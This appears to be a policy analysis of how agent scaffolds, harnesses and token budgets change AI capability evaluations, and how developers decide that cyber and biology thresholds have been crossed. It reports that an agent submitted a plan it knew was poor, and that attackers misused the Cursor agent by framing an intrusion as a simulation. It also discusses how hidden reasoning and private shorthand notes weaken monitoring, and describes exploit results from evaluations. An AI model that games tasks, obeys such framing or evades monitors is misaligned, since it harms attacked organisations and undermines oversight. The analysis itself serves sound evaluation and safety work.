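In the spring of 2023, a program called AutoGPT showed how little software an agent needed. It prompted GPT-4 to write a list of sub-tasks, put them in order, store them and carry them out, with access to the internet. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) report in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that AutoGPT was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub that April.

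Researchers quickly built better agent scaffolds. The Reflexion agent had GPT-4 review its last attempt at a task and included the lessons in the prompt for the next attempt. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, saved code for the actions it had worked out and reused that code to build more complex actions. Another group connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the system planned and carried out several chemical syntheses.

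In 2023, METR used agents to test whether models could replicate autonomously, meaning acquire resources and copy themselves to other computers. It built four agents and gave them tasks of increasing difficulty. The agents could generally find a password in a file system, according to Davidson and colleagues, but none of them managed to create a Bitcoin wallet, which a patient office worker could have done.

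The main AI companies now sell agents. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a simple loop much like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a loop, but it can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Both have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including a reminder to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

Teams of agents have also grown rapidly. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the team used nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and $20,000 of computation to produce 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build a working core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

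By November 2026, Anthropic was demonstrating teams about sixty times larger. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that an engineer at the company asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. The operating system starts up on a laptop and has a windowed interface and a login screen. Another team of 1,000 agents took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting a known proof so that a computer can check every step. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days, nearly nine times as long.

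These demonstrations show what a model and a scaffold can do together, but not how much the scaffold contributed. To measure the scaffold's contribution, Anthropic would have had to give the same jobs to a single agent with the same total budget, or to an older model with a thousand subagents. Anthropic also chose which projects to publicise, and all three suit teams of agents unusually well because a compiler, an operating system and a formal proof come with reliable automatic checks.

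A closer comparison suggests a smaller benefit. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and 93.3% as a team of agents. The team cut the failures by 44%, but a single agent could already answer most of the questions. A team probably adds more when a job is too large for one agent to finish in a reasonable time.

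### Expressing the gain as training computation

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare scaffolds with other improvements made after initial training, such as tools and better prompts. Different studies had used different tests, and a ten-point gain in mathematics might not mean the same as a ten-point gain in programming. They therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same result without the improvement:

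compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute a developer used to train the model, and C′ is the training compute the developer would have needed to match the improved model's performance without the improvement.

One example is LATS, an agent scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions and backs out of branches that look unpromising. On HumanEval, the set of short programming problems from OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with a simple prompt. GPT-4 took about ten times as much computation to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in training computation. However, LATS needed about 80 times the usual computation to answer each problem.

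| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | More than 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

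Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. The one-time cost was usually below 1% of the original training cost. Anthropic's first policy counted any ability that someone could add for less than 1% of the training cost, so it would have covered nearly all of them. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, and 1% of that is $500,000, or 25 times the cost of Carlini's compiler.

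The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and said they had little confidence in any single estimate. Their figure of about 400 for LATS on another test came from a trend line through two points. The gains can also be very narrow. Adding a searchable memory to one family of models improved performance on one body of text as much as a 43-fold increase in computation would, but barely helped on two others.

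Compute-equivalent gain also fails in the cases that matter most for safety. GPT-4 could not have synthesised a chemical without the software and equipment, however much computation OpenAI had used in training, so no value of C′ exists for that ability. Davidson and colleagues left many scaffolds out of their estimates for this reason, so an average of the published figures is a poor guide to abilities that only a complete system has.

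### One model under two harnesses

The largest recent measurement of a scaffold's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results for one model under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It designed the Standard harness to treat every company's models alike, and this harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the history when it gets long.

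| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points | Adapter's cost as a share of the Standard cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 | 66% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39 | 49% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45 | 46% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60 | 40% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 81 | 56% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 62 | 47% |

The scores depend partly on how few actions the agent uses compared with people, not only on the share of games it finished. At every level of effort, OpenAI's harness scored much higher and cost less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

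OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out each game again before every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol needed a sixth as many output tokens.

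News reports, including one from TNW, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness, so the new model was still a very large improvement, but the change of harness accounted for the other 37 points. A score is hard to use if the harness isn't named. 新智元's *最强Fable 5.2震撼发布！费马大定理30小时形式化，全面碾压Opus 5.5* (2026) reported a record 81% for Fable 5.2 without saying which harness Anthropic had used. The score would be a record only among results from the Standard harness.

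People outside the big developers can build such harnesses too. Strands Agents, a maker of open-source software for building agents, says its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. ARC Prize obtained the lower score on private games, and Strands may have used the public ones, so the true gain could be smaller. If the claim is even roughly right, outsiders more than doubled a released model's score without help from its developer.

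None of this shows that a harness would triple a model's skill at anything dangerous. The puzzles have fixed rules and clear goals, and memory is unusually important in them because an agent has to learn each game as it plays. But an agent attacking a real computer network also has to remember what it has found, so a tester whose harness deletes the model's reasoning could badly underestimate its hacking ability.

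### Letting the agent work for longer

Testers normally stop an agent after a certain number of tokens, to keep costs down and make results comparable. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI worked with Irregular, a security company, and used compaction so that models could use the extra length.

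A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, a developer could attempt each of 100 tasks ten times for about $10,000. An attacker could spend as much, so a test with a low token limit doesn't measure what the attacker can do.

AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, shows how much the token limit changes a time horizon. At 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete, with 80% reliability, cyber tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours. At 50 million tokens, that rose to roughly 14 hours. The longest task in the suite AISI described in May takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably extrapolates slightly beyond the tasks tested.

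A low token limit affects long tasks most, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows nearly in proportion to the time a person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to break into its simulated corporate network. No model could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model and might have found the result reassuring.

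Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that keeps the same token limit from year to year will underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. It can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

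A better model still matters more than a larger token budget, at least on AISI's simulated corporate network. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of attack steps completed rose nearly sixfold over the 18 months, from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. But anyone can buy more tokens today, and AISI notes that this takes no particular technical skill.

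### When a specialised scaffold adds little

METR measures time horizons with simpler scaffolds than Codex and Claude Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have put a great deal of work into. If the simpler scaffolds are worse, METR's time horizons might be too low. In February 2026, METR tested this by measuring Opus 4.5 with both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 with both Triframe and Codex. It then repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated the time horizons, a method called bootstrapping, to see how often each scaffold produced the longer one.

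Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR looked for ways the comparison could have been unfair. It read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial products had done much worse, found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces, and corrected the scores. It also worried that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. METR still thought that its versions of the two products were rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might do better in Codex.

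Some of the failures occurred because Codex and Claude Code usually work with a person who checks in from time to time, and METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the to-do list made it less likely to go back.

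This result need not contradict the one from ARC-AGI-3, because METR compared two workable loops, while ARC Prize compared a harness that discards most of a model's reasoning with one that keeps it. Together, the results suggest that recent models gain little from an elaborate scaffold but do much worse if the scaffold removes something they depend on, such as their reasoning.

Changes in training probably explain why elaborate scaffolds matter less than they did in 2023. AutoGPT had to prompt GPT-4 to make a plan and keep to it. Developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools, which strengthens habits such as planning, checking and recovering from errors, so the finished model does these things without a prompt. In an early sign of this, Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting gave smaller gains on more recent models.

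Training can also make a model better suited to a particular kind of scaffold. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation and with compaction when the conversation gets too long, and runs them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex. A neutral harness that works differently tests such a model in conditions it wasn't trained for. Differences between scaffolds also make it difficult to compare models over many years. When METR moved its tests to new software in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the oldest would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

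Training can replace some of what a scaffold adds, such as planning, but it can't give a model a network connection, a bigger budget or a thousand copies of itself. Training may even make these additions more useful, since a model that recovers from its mistakes can use 50 million tokens productively, while an older one would have used most of them without making progress. In cybersecurity, AISI's results point to a large effect from the simplest change a user can make, so a developer that read only METR's result might wrongly conclude that scaffolds no longer matter.

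### Whether scaffolds make surprises more likely

Anthropic's original fourfold testing interval and sixfold safety margin left a factor of only 1.5 to spare. If a model grew by the full fourfold and someone then built a scaffold worth a fivefold increase in training computation, the total gain would be twentyfold, more than three times the margin.

That calculation assumes that the developer tested the bare model. If it tested with a good scaffold, only the improvement over that scaffold counts, and METR's comparison suggests that this may be close to zero for software tasks. The token limit is a bigger worry in cybersecurity. AISI earlier found that cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the 2.5-million-token limit. At that rate, models would take about 13 months to get from 2 hours to 14. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, 13 months of progress is equivalent to about a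 twentyfold increase in effective compute. That is far more than a sixfold margin would cover for a developer that tested at the lower limit. This conversion is very rough, but even a large error in it wouldn't change the conclusion.

Other people also use scaffolds in ways their makers didn't intend. In August 2026, hackers used the agent in Cursor, a popular programming tool, to attack seven companies by telling it that a break-in was only a simulation, Mediasat reported. The attackers didn't have to build an agent, because a legitimate company was already selling a good one.

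But scaffolds can also provide an early warning. A developer can give its current model a compute-heavy scaffold and a huge budget to see roughly what a later model will do with much less compute. For example, GPT-3.5 with LATS matched an ability that GPT-4 had with a simple prompt. Researchers showed in 2022 that prompting a model to reason step by step improved its answers, about two years before OpenAI released its first model trained to reason that way. On AISI's cyber tasks, the difference between the two budgets corresponds to about a year of warning. Forecasts based on small models have nothing to extrapolate from while those models score zero, but a scaffold may raise the score to a few successes.

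The warning is useful only if developers build better scaffolds than anyone else and do so early. If outsiders find the improvement first, developers learn about it at the same time as attackers. The warning also doesn't cover abilities that no current scaffold can bring out.

Scaffolds can also make an AI system easier to supervise. A system that works by writing plans, notes and messages leaves a record that a person or a monitoring program can read, while a more capable model that did the same work internally in a single step would not. A weaker model in a transparent scaffold may therefore be safer than a stronger model that is equally capable on its own.

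This advantage is shrinking. In ARC Prize's tests, the best-performing harness preserved reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't see. Even Astra's visible notes were in a private shorthand. In one game it noted that it should "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which ARC Prize could interpret because it knew the puzzle. Such notes would be much harder for a monitor to interpret if they came from an unfamiliar task. A thousand agents working for eight days also write far more than any person could read, so another model has to do most of the monitoring.

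### Which scaffold the developers test

The three largest developers all accept in their policies that testing a bare model is not enough. Google DeepMind's framework, which describes the aim most clearly, says the company tries to give a model appropriate scaffolding and other additions so that tests also reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. The framework doesn't specify which scaffold to use, how many tokens to allow or how far ahead to look.

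OpenAI's framework calls for tests that approximate everything an adversary could get out of a model, using the highest settings and, where relevant, custom scaffolds. It also requires major new agents to have their own assessment, which makes it the most explicit policy about testing a whole system. In its work on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI recommended that other testers use the same settings as its products. This advice serves its commercial interests, since those settings raise its scores, but they are also the more cautious choice when testing for dangerous capabilities.

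Anthropic's policy of May 2025 asked testers to allow for the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. The company also listed multi-agent orchestration, the coordination of teams of agents, among the general capabilities it measured for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises that the model can coordinate "more than a thousand subagents". General capability tests show how useful such a team is. To show how much more dangerous it is than a single agent, Anthropic would need to run its cyber and biology tests with both and publish the difference.

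Outside testers often have to rely on what the developer tells them about its scaffolds. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its judgement partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and about the tools and permissions the model would have. METR could run its own scaffolds, but it couldn't know whether OpenAI had a much better one internally. Such assertions may be accurate, but readers of METR's report can't check them.

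No developer can test every system that someone might build. Five scaffolds, four token limits and three team sizes make 60 combinations, and a single run like Anthropic's operating-system project takes eight days. AISI takes the more practical approach of testing a model at several token limits and plotting its score against the number of tokens. If the curve has flattened, more tokens probably won't raise the score much, but if it is still rising at the end, the last score is only a lower bound. AISI is also trying to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones, which would make the method much easier to use before a release.

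ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labeled scores from both of its harnesses. Developers could do the same for dangerous capabilities by reporting one result with a common, simple scaffold and another with the strongest system they can build. They would use the first to track how quickly models are improving and compare the second with a threshold. A large difference between the two would also indicate that the second result depends heavily on engineering that outsiders may soon improve.

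### Models that no one can recall

If a better scaffold makes a closed model dangerous, the developer can still limit how many agents or tokens a customer uses, add a filter or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for a model whose weights it has published, and each new scaffold adds to what people can do with the copies they have already downloaded.

The safety margin for such a model therefore has to last for as long as anyone might use it, not just until the next test. Suppose a developer publishes a model with a sixfold margin. If better scaffolds and fine-tuning help as much each year as doubling the training computation, the margin lasts about two years and seven months. If they help as much as quadrupling it, the margin lasts less than 16 months. Nobody knows the real rate, and it may fall as people exhaust the easy improvements.

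Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. That was a reasonable way to estimate this margin, but it used the methods of August 2025. Anyone can now run the same weights in a newer scaffold for 50 million tokens at a time. The improvement might be modest, since AISI found that older models gain less from large token budgets. But people with the weights can also train the model further on records of successful agents, which can teach it some of the habits that let newer models benefit from long runs.

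## How developers decide that a threshold has been crossed

A capability threshold describes what someone could do with a model in the real world, so a developer has to interpret test scores to decide whether a model has crossed one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company decides in advance which score on each automated test would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower evidence, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. The group doesn't have to follow the scores chosen in advance and makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

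### The biology and cyber thresholds

The table paraphrases thresholds from OpenAI, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists.

| Threshold | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known threat | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release. For cyber, also protection against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use |
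| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full production cycle without human help | Builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
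| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and use a catastrophic weapon | None | Misuse classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming and security controls |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | None | Equally strong safeguards over more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |
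| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security, and a documented safety argument before general release |

OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic's baseline is a world in which the best AI dates from 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, developers can notice when a series of small improvements adds up.

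Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered models that significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, but only with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new threshold is broader because it includes less destructive weapons, but narrower because the model now has to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that only doubled an expert team's speed could plausibly meet the February definition but not the new one. The large time savings that graders estimated for Mythos 5.2 would probably have counted for more under the February wording.

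Anthropic restricts what most customers can do with its models in cybersecurity, but it has no cyber threshold. It can therefore tighten or loosen those restrictions without formally deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical capability level. The alert meant a later version might reach the critical level within months, so the company began preparing its response. A separate warning level lets a developer act early without claiming the model is already dangerous.

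Meta's 2025 framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and sets thresholds by how much a model would contribute to them. Meta doesn't release a model that would significantly help someone bring about such an outcome, and it stops developing a model that would uniquely enable one. xAI's August 2025 framework set a numerical threshold for how well safeguards work rather than how capable the model is. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons.

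### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, so the group may now consider the same model more than once.

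At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft the risk assessment and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being just as risky. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

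At Google DeepMind, internal safety councils review the response to an alert. At all three companies, the people who make the final decision work for the business that will sell the model.

### Crossed, ruled out or uncertain

Because a test score is only a lower bound, testers have to allow for what better elicitation might add. Suppose they measure hacking skill on a scale where the danger begins at T. They obtain a score of s, and they think that better elicitation could add at most e. There are three possible verdicts:

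- if s ≥ T, the model has crossed the threshold
- if s + e < T, the testers can rule out that it has crossed
- otherwise, they can't tell

If the threshold is 70 and a test could understate a model's ability by up to 15 points, a model that scores 72 has crossed the threshold and one that scores 50 has not. A model that scores 60 may or may not have crossed it, because its true ability could be anywhere from 60 to 75. If scores rise by five points a month, the developer will be unable to tell for three months whether the model has crossed. Better elicitation shortens this period by reducing the amount by which the test could understate ability.

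A high test score proves that a model has crossed a threshold only if the test closely resembles the danger. Cyber tests often do, because developers can run an exploit and see whether it takes over the target computer. No responsible company will build a biological weapon to see whether a model's instructions work, so biology tests can't resemble the danger as closely. Developers can therefore remain unsure whether a model has crossed a biological threshold long after it has done very well on every written test.

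Several developers treat the uncertain case as if the model had crossed. The reasoning is about the relative cost of the two mistakes. Suppose that safeguards cost K, that they would prevent harm of H if the model really has crossed, and that the probability of this is p. The safeguards are worth having if

p × H > K

If the preventable harm is 50 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should adopt them whenever it thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, rather than wait for proof. If the response cost ten times as much, as a halt to development might, and the harm were the same, the required probability would rise to 20%.

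Nobody knows H precisely, but OpenAI has described some of the computation and delays involved. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the model activity it covered. Only part of this monitoring resulted from a precautionary verdict, because OpenAI also monitored training and tests of somewhat weaker models. On 18 August, 11 days after OpenAI announced its uncertainty about Astra, a significant number of projects involving the model were still on hold.

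Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the released model's safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted. They might slow or stop defensive security work, long-running agents and even tasks that appear unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface would stop. A security team that can't use the best model to find flaws may leave them open to attackers, so caution can also make systems less safe.

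### The first precautionary verdicts

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the safeguards it calls ASL-3, which it had never activated before. It said it could no longer rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model could significantly help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, but it had not concluded that Opus 4 could do so. In one small trial, participants who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial scored written plans, so it did not show how many of them would have worked.

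Eight days before the release, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, according to its change log. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past the model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. That is a fair argument about novices seeking weapons, but it is uncomfortable that Anthropic loosened the standard just before having to meet it for the first time.

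OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that let a model use a browser and other tools to carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as having reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls that, a month before this decision, the company had described how it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached that threshold.

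GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Again, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

Later evidence supports some of these decisions better than others. The trial of novices by Hong and colleagues suggests that Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent may not have crossed the thresholds if these are read strictly, though the trial was too small to settle this. The cyber precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex looks better justified and was at most a few months early, because by August 2026 OpenAI had assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold.

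All three decisions also put a fairly small burden on the company. None required it to stop developing a model, and Anthropic later wrote that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. The decisions are good evidence that developers will act before they are certain a threshold has been crossed when the response is ready and they can still release the product, but much weaker evidence of what developers will do when the response is a long delay.

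### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

Astra was a harder test because the Critical threshold calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after testing the unreleased model over the previous few days, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day, saying that the tests showed significant advances in programming and cybersecurity and that it had also relied on expert assessments, but it gave no scores. Without waiting to confirm that Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI immediately paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements.

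OpenAI reached a firm conclusion on 1 September, with much more evidence. It had first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training. The company therefore built another benchmark from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

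During this test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an attack. This is better evidence than the perfect score, because the model could not have memorised flaws that no one had disclosed.

Experts then led assessments on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built a series of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI concluded from all this that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

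These results clearly show a dangerous ability, but they don't exactly match the written threshold, which requires exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention. OpenAI's published examples cover a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, and experts led two of the assessments. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released on 3 September, summarises the finding as an ability to attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which is a little less demanding than no human intervention at all. OpenAI may have had unpublished evidence. On the published evidence, a strict reader could have called the case unproven, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

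OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical in the same post in which it judged the safeguards good enough for release, so the firm verdict never triggered the framework's most drastic consequence, a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. This doesn't mean OpenAI ignored its own rule, because it had already delayed parts of Astra's development while the verdict was uncertain. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reached the verdict once the evidence was complete or waited until the safeguards were ready.

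OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that the rewrite was in progress. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI was still applying the two conditions from the 2025 text.

### The dispute over vague thresholds

The thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "reasonably", which leave a company a lot of room for interpretation. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and objects to its use of the word "automating". AI might make human hackers vastly more effective before it automates any of their work, so a model could be dangerous without reaching the threshold. The post also describes the Critical threshold as extremely high and complains that OpenAI hasn't made clear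 how much assurance it would need that its safeguards work. Less than 17 months after publishing that version of the framework, OpenAI judged that a model had reached Critical.

Anthropic has conceded much of the criticism. In February 2026 it wrote that capability levels set in advance had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials are too slow to settle the question.

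Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its public case. A company can justify its own safeguards as a precaution because it cannot rule out that a threshold has been crossed, but this reasoning is much less likely to convince a competitor or a legislature to accept expensive safeguards.

In his review of Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He agreed that the model was below CB-2, and he thinks the company's decisions are good most of the time, but he complained that Anthropic had not said what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The feasibility scores stayed at or below 3 out of 10, and readers can't tell whether a 5 would have changed anything. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an earlier post on his blog,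 identifies flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle, so Anthropic probably left the number out deliberately.

When Anthropic dropped fixed tests in October 2024, it argued that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or give a warning well before a model reaches the real threshold. Its best tests also changed so often that asking the board to approve each one beforehand was impractical.

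In its first policy, Anthropic treated an early ability to replicate autonomously as a reason for stricter safeguards. It later decided that the level of ability it had first considered did not require them, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. In biology, models that later gave novices no detectable help in the laboratory would have crossed a danger threshold based on quick written tests. By contrast, no score on ExploitBench could have distinguished Astra from a still stronger model.

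xAI's figure of 1 in 20 shows how a number can be precise without saying much about risk. If a model answers 5% of restricted requests and each attempt is independent, someone who rephrases a request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A model could satisfy the rule and still be quite easy to misuse.

But this doesn't establish that judgement is more accurate. Critics can count the failures of a fixed line, but they can hardly catch a mistake by a company that never says what result would change its mind. In the four cases from Opus 4 to Astra, judgement led to caution, so vagueness did no obvious harm. Judgement did not lead to caution with Mythos 5.2, and there the public has to trust Anthropic's reading of the evidence.

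Developers could keep their discretion and still answer Mowshowitz's question. Before a test, Anthropic could publish which result would require an outside review, such as two teams scoring at least 6 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic would still decide whether the model had reached CB-2, so a badly chosen number would lead only to an unnecessary review. OpenAI already sets scores for its automated tests in advance and uses them internally in roughly this way, but its framework doesn't list them. If OpenAI published them, outsiders could see when its Safety Advisory Group had overruled a warning.

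OpenAI recently proposed shared numerical limits based partly on perplexity. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, common standards are partly meant to keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures. A numerical limit does little to reduce companies' discretion if each company does its own measuring.

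What a developer has to prove may matter more than whether it relies on numbers or judgement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed that developers should have to document a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer would then have to show that continuing was safe enough, whether or not anyone had proved that the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, and it would still be judging its own argument.

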